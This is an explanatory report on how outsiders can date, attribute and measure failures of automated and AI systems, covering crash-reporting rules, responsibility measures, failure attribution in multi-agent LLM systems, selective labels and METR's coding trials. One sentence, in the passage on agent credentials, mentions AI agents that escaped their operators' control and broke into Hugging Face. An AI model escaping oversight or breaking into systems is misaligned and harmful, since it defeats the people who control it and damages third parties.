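Losses alone are a poor guide to when a failure began, even after a reader has established that there was one. The failure that takes about 25 weeks to detect adds a weekly loss, *d*, equal to half the standard deviation of ordinary losses, *s*. A standard approximation gives its starting date a 95% margin of error of 11 × (*s*/*d*)² weeks in either direction, or 44 weeks. For a failure four times as large, the margin is about three weeks. Waiting for more data hardly helps, because losses from long after the start carry no information about when the failure began.

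Suppose an investigator can date a failure only to within 44 weeks either way. If the operator makes two changes to its systems every working day, that 88-week period contains 880 changes. A test that wrongly implicates 5% of harmless changes would flag about 44 of them, in addition to the one that caused the failure. If the investigator knows the day, there are only two changes to examine.

If the operator has kept its old versions and can reproduce the fault, it can search for the change responsible by halves. It tests the version from the middle of the period, rules out half the changes and repeats, which takes ten tests for 880 changes. A competitor or regulator can't do this without the operator's help, but a competitor can still check its own records against a date. If another firm's system went wrong on the day a shared supplier released an update, every customer of that supplier knows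 to examine that update.

A firm that can date a failure also knows which records to keep. Logs take up space and often contain personal data, so firms delete them on a schedule. If a firm deletes its logs after 90 days and discovers a failure 25 weeks after it began, the records from the start of the failure are gone. An early warning with even an approximate date would let the firm stop the deletion in time.

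Gradual drift is harder to date, because the system itself may not have changed. A model that predicts which customers will repay can become less accurate because the customers change, and its operator can truthfully say that it changed nothing. If the model's error rate starts at 2% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each month, a reader who tolerates 3% will date the failure to the tenth month, and one who tolerates 4% will date it to the twentieth. The disagreement can't be settled from logs, because each date is correct by that reader's standard.

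Staged rollout makes a failure harder for outsiders to date but easier for the operator. Software firms often give a new version to 1% of users, then to 10%, and eventually to everyone. If the new version would cost $1 million a day at full scale, it costs $10,000 a day at first, and someone who sees only the total sees losses rise gradually over weeks. The operator knows which users had the new version on each day and can compare them with the rest. It may find the fault while only 1% of users have the new version, as staged rollout is meant to allow, and outsiders may then never hear of the failure.

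### A rule that creates a date

When a failure has no obvious date, a regulator can tie its reporting rule to an event that has one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, uses crashes. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed while the driver stays fully attentive. Companies must report certain crashes if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. An attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if the vehicle rejected it.

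The impact gives the time, and the 30-second test links the crash to the automation before anyone has worked out the cause. Under the test, a company can't leave out a crash because the system handed control back to the driver just before impact. At 65 miles an hour, 30 seconds covers more than the last half mile before the crash. The limit is still arbitrary, and the test misses a system that created a dangerous situation and switched off 40 seconds before the crash.

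The amended order, which took effect on June 16, 2025, gives companies five days instead of one to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, and a news story or a customer's unverified claim counts as notice. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency often took several days to follow up. The agency keeps the five-day limit because valuable information could disappear if companies took longer.

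Companies report less serious crashes of automated driving systems in monthly reports. NHTSA rejected quarterly reports partly because manufacturers can update a vehicle's software remotely, so by the time one arrived, the vehicles might be running a different version from the one in use at the time of the crash. The amendment also ended the monthly statements in which companies confirmed that they had nothing to report, which saves paperwork but makes a company's silence harder to interpret.

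NHTSA publishes most of the information, but a company can ask it to keep three things confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within the conditions the system was designed for, and parts of the written account. If the version is withheld, a competitor can learn that another firm's vehicle crashed with the system engaged, but can't match the crash to a change in the software.

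The order also leaves out several kinds of fault:

- An automated vehicle that blocks a fire engine or stops in the middle of a junction generates no report unless there is a crash.
- If an automated vehicle brakes for no reason and another car nudges it from behind, the company need not report the crash when the damage is $1,000 or less and nobody is hurt.
- A Level 2 crash that only damages property, without setting off an air bag, goes unreported whatever the repair costs.
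- A fault that makes crashes slightly more common produces a series of dated crashes, but none of those dates is the day on which the fault entered the software.

NHTSA can and does investigate such problems by other means. In early July 2026 it raised concerns with developers about automated vehicles that had impeded emergency crews, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026). The federal government is also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such requirements could make it possible to date failures that can't be dated under the crash order. If a vehicle had to clear the way for an ambulance within a set number of seconds, each breach would have a time, a place and a vehicle, even without any contact.

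## Attribution: whether one system can be identified as the cause

If an automated vehicle blocks an ambulance, its sensors may have missed the siren, its software may have misjudged a gap, or a remote supervisor may have given it a bad instruction. A record of the time and place doesn't show which of these happened. To learn from the failure, outsiders need to know which component failed, which company was operating the vehicle, and whether other companies' vehicles have the same fault.

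Some questions about who or what caused a failure may be answered long before others. The name on a vehicle identifies its operator at once, but investigators may need months to find the faulty component. Sometimes they never agree on a cause. Economists and regulators have argued for years about what set off the flash crash of 2010, although they know to the minute when it happened.

A rival mainly wants to know whether it has the same fault. Suppose a bank's lending program approves bad loans because the bank gave it faulty data. A rival with good data can keep its own program and try to win the bank's customers. But if the fault is in software that both banks bought from the same supplier, the rival should stop using that software until somebody fixes it.

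### When several faults would each have been enough

The usual starting point in law and philosophy is the but-for test, under which one thing caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test works well when only one thing went wrong, but it fails when either of two faults would have caused the loss by itself, because neither fault then counts as a cause.

Suppose a company uses two programs to check invoices, and both wrongly approve a fake one. If the company pays only when both approve, either program could have stopped the payment, so each error is a but-for cause. If the company pays when either approves, the programs have made the same mistakes, but neither error is a but-for cause because the other program's approval would have been enough.

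*Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, deals with this by changing some of the other facts before applying the test. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of zero. The paper's main example is an election that one candidate wins 11–0.

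1. If one voter had switched sides, the candidate would still have won 10–1, so no single vote is a but-for cause of the victory.
2. If five voters had switched, the result would have been 6–5.
3. Each of the six remaining votes would then have been decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

When the vote is actually 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so its degree is 1. For the company that pays if either program approves, *k* is 1, so each program's degree is 1/2.

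The full definition also excludes causes that never took effect. In an example Chockler and Halpern take from the philosophical literature, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's would have. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. To apply this to two trading programs that both placed disastrous orders, an investigator must know which order went through first.

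These degrees of responsibility don't add up to one, so a court can't use them to divide damages. The eleven voters' degrees add up to 1.83, and those of the six winning voters in a 6–5 election add up to 6. The degrees may also not reflect how much each party contributed. In an example from a later restatement, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 1,000 votes and another only one. If the first could have split the 1,000 votes between the candidates, the second still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

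The Shapley value, a method from game theory, always divides the whole outcome among the causes. In the election, one adds the voters one at a time in every possible order and credits whoever completes the majority. Each of the eleven voters comes sixth in one-eleventh of the orders, so each gets 1/11 of the credit. A single vote alongside a block of 1,000 gets none. This is more sensible for dividing compensation, but it requires estimating what would have happened under every combination of causes, and the number of combinations doubles with each cause added.

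### How investors and customers assign fault

Air crashes are a good test of whether markets respond to attribution, because investigators publish a cause for most of them. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, compared airlines' share prices after 34 crashes that involved pilot error and 22 in which the airline was not at fault. According to Rose's (1991) review, *Fear of Flying?*, shares fell by about 1.6% in one day and 2.3% in two days after the pilot-error crashes. Over the five years after a crash that was its fault, an airline also paid extra for liability insurance, totalling about 90% of a year's premium. Higher insurance costs accounted for a third to a half of the fall in the airline's value.

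Mitchell and Maloney concluded that the market doesn't penalise airlines for crashes they didn't cause. Rose was less sure, because the estimated share-price falls after those crashes were about half as large as after crashes the airlines did cause, and very imprecise. A statistical test could not rule out that investors had reacted the same way to both kinds of crash.

More recent evidence on aircraft manufacturers supports the view that investors distinguish accidents that may be the manufacturer's fault from those that are not. Krieger and Chen (2015), in *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault*, found that a manufacturer's shares fell by almost half a percent more than expected after a typical accident. The initial fall was statistically significant only when the manufacturer was potentially at fault. In those cases the shares kept falling for weeks,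 while in the others they recovered. These later movements are stronger evidence than the initial falls, which could have been similar in size even though only one was statistically significant.

The crash of an American Airlines DC-10 in Chicago in May 1979, which killed 273 people, raised the possibility of a fault in an aircraft that many airlines flew. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its market value in the first four days and roughly another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every DC-10. On that news, American's shares fell 5.3% and those of other airlines that flew DC-10s fell 2.9%, while the shares of airlines without DC-10s were unaffected. McDonnell Douglas' shares recovered some of their losses after evidence emerged that poor maintenance was the likely cause.

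Investors had been able to separate the airlines that might have the fault from those that couldn't, because anyone can find out which aircraft an airline flies. Rose points out that the grounding itself cost DC-10 operators money and threatened the manufacturer with expensive modifications, so investors may have been reacting to the FAA's decision rather than judging the aircraft's safety. After the crash alone, the airlines' shares had fallen only about 2%, too little to distinguish from chance.

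Customers also judge which companies a failure reflects on, though not always correctly. *On the tip of the brain* (Paruchuri, Pollock and Kumar, 2019) studied a 2015 outbreak of E. coli food poisoning at the Seattle branches of Chipotle, a Mexican restaurant chain. Other restaurants' reputations improved, but only if they served Mexican food and were close to a Chipotle, and only while the outbreak was fresh in people's minds. The paper's explanation is that customers blamed something that set Chipotle apart from its rivals.

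That benefited the nearby restaurants, and it would be good for safety if they really were cleaner. A firm that uses the same faulty software as a disgraced competitor could benefit in the same way, but its new customers would face the same risk as before, and the firm would have less reason to look for the fault.

Ho and colleagues (2013) found that rival airlines' shares fell after crashes with many deaths and rose somewhat after crashes with few, according to *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters* by Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues. One possible reason is that passengers switch airlines after a small accident but avoid flying after a disaster. If so, a large loss can lead people to blame a whole industry even when only one firm is at fault.

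### Learning from unclear causes

Rivals can learn a good deal from a failure before anyone establishes its cause. In *Noise as Signal in Learning from Rare Events*, Maslach, Branzei and colleagues (2018) studied how makers of medical devices use a public collection of reports about devices that may have harmed patients. The firms pieced together individual reports that others might have dismissed as noise, and used them to identify possibilities they hadn't considered. They didn't concentrate on companies like themselves or copy what those companies did. They had to supply their own context to interpret the reports, which a specialist in the same field is well placed to do.

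Unclear reports seem less useful when a firm has to decide whether to recall its own product. *Judgement bias in medical device recall decisions* (Medical Xpress, 2017) summarises a study by Mukherjee and Sinha, which found that manufacturers were more likely to under-react when user reports were noisy. The two findings are compatible because an engineer can test an idea from a doubtful report at little cost, whereas a recall is expensive, and a manufacturer that would rather avoid one can cite the doubt as a reason not to act. A rival reading about another firm's AI failure is in the engineer's position, so even reports that establish no cause are worth publishing.

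A clear cause can also distract people from other dangers. Park, Lehman and Ramanujam (2023), in *Driven to Distraction*, examined accident reports that US natural gas pipeline operators filed between 2002 and 2012. After operators attributed a failure to human error, they had fewer failures of that kind but more from other causes. Operators learned less from failures with other causes. Park and colleagues argue that human error draws attention away from other risks, and their simulations and text analysis of the reports support this explanation.

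### The person who approved the decision

This bias is a particular problem when a firm automates a decision but keeps an employee to sign it off. That employee may take the blame for a failure even if they had little control over what the system did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the person shields the system from blame as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash.

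Suppose an employee has to approve 500 of a program's decisions in an eight-hour day, with less than a minute for each. One decision in a thousand is seriously wrong, and nothing on the screen distinguishes it from the rest. If the employee approves a wrong one and it causes a loss, the approval is a but-for cause, because a refusal would have prevented the loss. The program's error and the manager's decision to set up the process are also but-for causes. The employer can therefore blame the employee without saying anything false.

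Chockler and Halpern's separate measure of blame gives a fairer result. It is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew when they acted. They note that what the person ought to have known may matter more in law. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

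On this measure, the employee's blame for approving the wrong decision is about 1/1,000, because that was the chance that any one approval would cause a loss. Over 20 working days, however, the employee approves 10,000 decisions, and about ten of them will be wrong. If the manager knew the error rate and the workload, the manager could be almost certain that some wrong decisions would be approved, so the manager's degree of blame for that outcome is close to 1.

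If the firm reports the loss as human error, its rivals will conclude that they need more careful employees. They won't learn that the program makes mistakes no employee could catch at the speed it runs, even though they may be running it just as fast.

### Finding the mistake in a chain of AI agents

Attribution within a system becomes harder when several AI agents share a task. One may plan the work, another search the web and a third write the answer, and an early mistake can pass through all of them before anyone notices. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a test of identifying which agent was responsible for a failure and at which step it made the decisive error. The test uses 184 failures by 127 such systems, all based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

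Three experts spent about 84 hours reading the logs and labelling the failures, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their judgments before discussing them. Zhang and colleagues then had language models look for the error by reading the whole log at once, by reading it one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. At best, the models identified the agent responsible 53.5% of the time and the step 14.2% of the time. On logs from the one hand-designed system, no method identified the step more than 8.77% of the time.

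Those figures are for models from early 2025, and researchers have since improved on them. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best accuracy at finding the step on both parts of the test, using a method that models how an error spreads from agent to agent. Every method it compared was still much worse at finding the step than at finding the agent. The new method and the previous leader were also less accurate at finding the agent on some of the longer logs, possibly because both detect only particular patterns of failure.

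*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the low scores on Who&When are partly due to the test's labels, which allow only one answer per failure although experts can often defend several. On a new test that accepts more than one answer, language models did well when researchers sampled their answers repeatedly, and the models' reasoning largely agreed with that of human experts. This result is more useful to a developer who wants a list of things to fix than to a regulator, because if several explanations are defensible, the operator can choose the one least damaging to it.

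The answer also depends on how one defines a decisive error. Zhang and colleagues apply a but-for test, in which an error is decisive if correcting that step would have turned failure into success. If several steps qualify, they choose the earliest. They assume that the agents act correctly after the correction. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) instead lets the agents continue as they normally would, mistakes included. Suppose one agent makes a fatal mistake at step 3 and another makes an unrelated one at step 7. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, step 3 is decisive. Under the other definition, there may be no decisive step, because the system would still fail if only one mistake were corrected.

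Who&When Pro, a larger successor, does not rely on experts' judgment. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the test's creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. But a test built this way contains only failures with a but-for cause, so a method could score well on it and still do badly on failures with two sufficient causes. Such failures may be common in systems that have been running for a while without close supervision. *DeFA* (2026) reports that even in this test, some failures have more than one acceptable answer.

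### Reading a log and rerunning it

Most of these methods work by reading a log. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), for example, has a model reread the log several times. On later passes, the model can change its answer only to an earlier mistake that it can support with an exact quotation. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) objects that reading alone cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. An agent may misread a web page just before a task fails, but the task might have failed anyway. To find out, someone has to correct the mistake and run the system again from that point.

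Because a language model's answers can vary between runs, one rerun proves little. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a step many times, measures how far the range of outcomes shifts, and uses the Shapley value where causes interact. The smaller the step's effect, the more reruns are needed. If the system fails 90% of the time from a given point and correcting one step cuts that to 60%, an investigator needs about 23 runs with the correction and 23 without, for the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detection as before. If the correction cuts failures only to 80%, the investigator needs about 155 of each.

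A rerun can also test whether a proposed correction improves the outcome. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis this way, even if the correction comes after the original mistake. For example, a final check that catches a false invoice would count, whoever created the invoice. That is enough for a rival looking for a safeguard, but a court deciding who should pay also needs to know who made the original mistake.

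Outsiders can rarely do any of this. They would need the model, its settings, its tools and a copy of all its inputs, and some of these will have changed since the failure. A supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model, and a website the agent used may now have different content.

### One model behind many operators

Many companies build their products on the same base model, a general-purpose AI model that one supplier trains and others adapt with their own instructions and data. A fault in the base model can cause losses at dozens of companies. Each company sees only its own losses, and may spend weeks adjusting its instructions to fix a problem in a model it can't change.

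An outsider could look for a shared fault by comparing companies that use the model with companies that don't, as investors did with the DC-10. This becomes harder as more companies use the model, so the faults that could do the most damage are the hardest to trace this way. Suppose five companies report similar failures and all five use the same model. If half the industry uses that model, the chance that all five would use it by coincidence is about 3%, which is good reason to suspect the model. If 90% of the industry uses it, the chance is 59%, and the pattern is almost no evidence of a shared fault.

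The comparison also requires knowing which model each company uses. Companies often don't disclose this, and some use several models or switch between them. The supplier is best placed to see the pattern, since complaints from all its customers may reach it, but it also stands to lose the most business by announcing it.

A fault in the base model may do harm only at companies that lack some other safeguard. Suppose a model occasionally invents account numbers, and a bank sends payments to them without checking that they exist. A payment goes astray only because of both failings, so each passes the but-for test, and the bank and the supplier can truthfully blame each other. A competitor needs to know about both failings, because if it uses the same model but checks account numbers, it is safe from this particular loss.

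### Logs, identifiers and the EU's reporting rule

A detailed log with exact times can establish which of two orders went through first, who approved a decision and how long they looked at it. To find the cause, an investigator also needs to be able to rerun the system, so the operator has to save the version of the model, its settings and the information it received at each step. Saving all this is expensive, and much of it may be confidential. A regulator could reasonably require it for decisions that can do serious harm and accept a simpler record for the rest.

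If an AI agent has to present an identifying credential when it places an order or signs a contract, the other party can tell which company is responsible for it. A credential that also gives the base model and its version would help regulators find faults shared by agents built on the same model, but it would not help them find the faulty step. Credentials would also do little about agents that have escaped their operator's control, like those that broke into Hugging Face, since such an agent might present no credential or a stolen one.

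The European Union's AI Act makes causation part of its reporting rules. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to national authorities. The provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, which may not be the company that operates it. It must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The EU is phasing in the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

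"Reasonable likelihood" is a sensibly low standard, and the 15-day limit prevents a provider from investigating forever. But the act defines a serious incident as one in which the system's failure "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious damage to health or property, or certain other harms. A provider that believes its system didn't cause the harm can therefore conclude that there was no serious incident to report. The authorities might disagree, but only if they learn of the harm from someone else.

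Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This could preserve the version that investigators need for a rerun, at least when the provider accepts that the incident is its concern.

The US crash-reporting order requires providers to report a crash based only on whether the automation was on within 30 seconds of it, so they don't have to judge whether the automation was the cause. The reports therefore include many crashes that the automation did not cause, such as those in which a stationary vehicle was hit from behind, and the regulator has to sort them out. A similar rule could apply to other automated decisions. For example, it could require hospitals that use a sepsis prediction tool to report every sepsis death among the patients it had assessed, whether or not anyone blamed the tool.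 Some of those patients would have died however good the tool was, so the reports would be useful only if the regulator could estimate how many.

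## A baseline: what would have happened otherwise

The loss from a failure is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so outsiders need an estimate of it, called a baseline.

The estimate depends on what "otherwise" means. Suppose a hospital uses a tool to predict sepsis, and 40 of the 1,000 patients it assesses die. Without any tool, 45 would have died, and with a tool that worked as advertised, 30 would have. The hospital can correctly say that the tool saved five lives, and a patient's lawyer can correctly say that its faults caused ten deaths. A rival deciding whether to buy such a tool needs the comparison with no tool, while an engineer deciding whether to look for a fault needs the comparison with a working one.

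### Where a baseline can come from

The table lists five sources, roughly from the most to the least convincing when a failure is sudden.

| Baseline | What a reader has to assume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The price a minute earlier | Nothing else moved the price in that minute | Useless for losses that build up over months |
| The old procedure, run in parallel on the same cases | Staff decide as carefully as if their decisions counted | Only one of the two decisions takes effect, so the outcome of the other is unknown |
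| A randomly chosen group left to the old procedure | The treatment of one group doesn't affect the other | Costs money and takes time |
| Rivals without the system | They would otherwise have fared about the same | Firms that adopt a system differ from firms that don't |
| A forecast | The forecaster knows the normal level and how it will change | Errors grow with time, and the operator often makes the forecast |

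For a gradual failure, a randomly chosen comparison group is the best baseline. A recession or a new kind of fraud affects both groups, so it cannot explain a difference between them. Rivals are a less reliable baseline. For example, in the study of how software vendors' shares responded to news about AI agents, trading rose almost as much at the comparison firms as at the vendors.

Using a comparison group increases the amount of data a reader needs. A reader who knows the normal level of losses needs about 6.2 × (*s*/*d*)² weeks of data to detect a failure, where *s* is the standard deviation of ordinary weekly losses and *d* is the extra weekly loss. A reader who has to estimate the normal level from a group that varies just as much is subtracting one noisy average from another. Over *n* weeks, the variance of the difference is *s*²/*n* + *s*²/*n*, twice the variance when the normal level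 is known, so the reader needs twice as many weeks from each group. If *s* is $1 million, detecting a failure that costs $500,000 a week takes about 50 weeks instead of 25.

That may still be much better than relying on past losses, because the normal level can drift. Suppose it changes each week by a random amount with a standard deviation of $100,000. The reader knows the level when the failure began and averages the losses over the next *n* weeks. Ordinary variation contributes *s*²/*n* to the error variance of this average, and drift contributes about *n* × ($100,000)²/3. The first term shrinks as the weeks pass and the second grows, so their total is smallest after about 17 weeks. Even then, the reader has an 80% chance of detecting a failure only if it costs at least $860,000 a week. Giving more weight to the earliest weeks lowers this limit only to about $810,000.

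The reader may therefore never detect the $500,000 failure, however long they wait. If the comparison group's losses drift in the same way, subtracting them removes the drift, and 50 weeks are enough to detect the failure.

### The outcomes that refusals erase

Some automated decisions destroy the evidence that would show whether they were right. Suppose a bank earns $1,000 on each loan that a customer repays and loses $9,000 on each default, so that it breaks even when 10% of borrowers default. Its lending program receives 10,000 applications a year, approves 6,000 and refuses 4,000. It could misjudge 1,000 of the applicants in either direction:

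- It approves 1,000 people whose risk of default it puts at 6%, when the true risk is 15%. The bank gets 150 defaults instead of 60 and loses $500,000 on these loans. The defaults appear in its records.
- It refuses 1,000 people whose risk it puts at 15%, when the true risk is 6%. The bank gives up a profit of $400,000, and no record of the mistake exists because nobody lent these people any money.

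The bank can make the same wrong refusals every year while reporting a low default rate. If it retrains the program on its own loans, the data will not include the people it wrongly refused.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. A "label" is the outcome a model is supposed to predict, and past decisions determine which labels anyone can observe. In the paper's main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that defendant. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) met the same problem when comparing an algorithm with judges. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that testing a lending algorithm on approved applicants systematically misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

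In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the statistician Alexander D'Amour (2025) recalls running into the problem as a student, while advising a company on whether AI could improve its small loans. When the AI would have refused a loan that the company's loan officers had made, he could easily check its decision by seeing whether the borrower defaulted. But when the AI would have approved someone the officers had refused, there was no loan, so he couldn't see whether that person would have repaid it.

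Enough missing outcomes can make a test useless. Suppose the bank is still using loan officers and tries the program on last year's applications. The program would have approved 6,000 of them. The officers approved 5,200 of those, and 260 defaulted. They refused the other 800, so the bank doesn't know whether those applicants would have repaid. The program would have made the bank $3.4 million if all 800 had repaid and lost it $4.6 million if all had defaulted. Testing ten times as many applications wouldn't narrow the range of possible default rates, because there would also be ten times as many unknown outcomes.

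One can narrow the range by assuming that refused applicants aren't too different from approved ones with the same recorded details. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) limits how far the odds of an outcome can differ between the two groups and works out every level of risk consistent with that limit. Suppose that 5% of approved applicants with a certain income and credit history defaulted. If the odds for refused applicants with the same details could be up to twice as high or half as high, between 2.6% and 9.5% of them would have defaulted, and lending to them would have been profitable. If the odds could differ by a factor of three, the upper figure is 13.6%, and lending to them might have lost money. The bank can't tell from its records which factor is right, because that depends on what the loan officers noticed and didn't write down.

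Statisticians often correct for missing cases by giving extra weight to similar observed cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this works only if every kind of case has a reasonable chance of appearing in the data, and some kinds, such as offenders who are ineligible for bail, never appear. An automated system with a fixed cutoff makes this problem worse, because no one below the cutoff has any chance of appearing.

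Lakkaraju and Kleinberg's solution, called contraction, relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient loan officer approves 90 of every 100 applicants and a strict one approves 80, and the bank assigns applicants to them at random. A researcher takes the lenient officer's 90 loans and removes the ten that the program rates riskiest. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are all known, so the researcher can compare their default rate with that of the strict officer's 80. But once one program decides every application by the same rule, no lenient officer is left to supply the extra outcomes.

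Trading programs mostly avoid this problem. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) studies a program that trades crypto tokens and points out that a token's price keeps moving after the program declines to buy it. Anyone can look up the price an hour later. For a refused borrower, job applicant or bail applicant, there is no such outcome to look up unless somebody arranges to collect one. The later price is an imperfect baseline because the program's purchase might have moved it, but the difference is probably slight for a small order.

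### Learning from what competitors accept

People sometimes discover that a refusal was wrong because someone else accepted what they turned down. The publishers who rejected J. K. Rowling could see her books sell for Bloomsbury. *Learning from Omission Errors*, an undated manuscript submitted to the journal *Organization Science*, tested whether people learn from such evidence. It calls a wrong refusal an omission error and a wrong acceptance a commission error.

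In the main experiment, participants recruited online played a manager who decides, over 20 rounds, whether to launch a proposed car. Each car had an engine, a transmission and a body style, and each of these raised or lowered its profit by a fixed amount, so participants could apply what they learned from one car to the next. One group saw profits only for the cars they launched. Another also saw what the rejected cars would have earned. A third saw a competitor's cars and results instead.

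Among participants who saw only their own launches, each recent wrong launch raised the odds of a correct decision by 43%, while wrong rejections had no detectable effect. Participants who also saw the profits of rejected cars learned from wrong rejections, each of which raised the odds by 39%, but not from wrong launches. The researchers suspected that participants had too much information to process, but when the task was simplified, participants learned from wrong launches and showed little sign of learning from wrong rejections, even with full information.

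Among participants who could watch a competitor, those in the lead learned most clearly from their wrong rejections. Each wrong rejection raised the odds of a correct decision by 97% in the full task and 163% in the simpler one. Participants who were behind showed no reliable learning from wrong rejections. In another experiment, people who had spent more rounds in the lead paid more attention to the competitor, which may explain the difference.

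This is thin evidence about firms. The manuscript's 123 participants were playing for about a dollar, and several of the results, including the 97%, are significant only at the lenient 10% level. Participants also got immediate and certain feedback, which made their task easier than a bank's. But if the pattern holds in business, struggling firms have the most reason to automate in a hurry and are the least likely to notice good customers they turned away.

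Competitors also supply this evidence only if they decide differently from one another. If every bank in a city licenses the same lending program, they will all refuse much the same people, and no bank will have repayment records that could show the others were wrong to refuse them.

### METR's trials of AI coding tools

People who use a system every day can misjudge what they would have done without it. This happened in a trial run by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers and paid them $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects, whose code is public. The programmers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years.

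1. Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug. The tasks took two hours on average.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. METR then assigned each task at random. Developers could use any AI tools they liked on 136 tasks and none on the other 110. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.
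4. The developers recorded their screens as they worked and reported how long each task took, including changes that reviewers asked for.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

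The developers' predictions correlated well with the actual times (0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without), so the developers could tell a long task from a short one. But they were wrong about the effect of the AI, which is what a baseline measures. Without the 110 tasks done without AI, METR would have had only the developers' reports, and would have concluded that the tools worked well.

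By chance, random assignment made the tasks with AI slightly harder, and they took 34% longer in the raw data. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this using the developers' own forecasts of how long each task would take without AI, which reduced the figure to 19%. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could have been small. The researchers also warn against generalising, since these developers knew their projects very well and AI may help more with unfamiliar or simpler code.

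METR began a second trial with better AI tools in August 2025. It covered more than 800 tasks and included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but neither result rules out a slowdown of up to 9%. METR (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal of how AI was affecting developers' productivity by then, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without it.

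Recruiting and keeping participants became harder. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

For example, suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, an average saving of 23%. If the developer keeps 30 of those 40 tasks out of the study, the average saving on the remaining 70 is about 11%. Even if those 70 tasks were perfectly randomised, the estimate would be only about half the average saving across all 100.

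The developers' reluctance damaged the comparison group, though METR thinks it affected only a minority of developers and tasks. METR had cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. METR believes the true speedup was probably larger than it measured. A company's test could be biased in the opposite direction. If a manager excludes the most difficult cases, the automated system will look better than it is.

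METR is considering several other designs, all with drawbacks. Shorter experiments with higher pay would keep more developers in the trial but cost more per hour. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing their own, but the tasks would no longer be their real work. Assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it would reduce the selection of tasks, but more of those who depend on AI would refuse to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

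### How comparison groups disappear

The developers in METR's study could still work without AI, but an operator's staff may lose that ability after some years of delegation. Suppose a bank replaces loan officers who make serious mistakes in 3% of cases with a program that makes them in 4%. Five years later, the few remaining officers are out of practice and make serious mistakes in 6% of cases. A new trial would show the program reducing mistakes by a third, although the bank would have been better off never introducing it. The bank could correctly use that result to decide whether to switch the program off today, but it would mislead a rival that still has skilled officers and is deciding whether to adopt the program.

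The old procedure can also disappear in more ordinary ways. A firm lets the licence for its old software lapse, stops collecting the information that staff used to ask for, or reorganises its offices around the faster system. It would then have to rebuild a department to test the new system against the old procedure.

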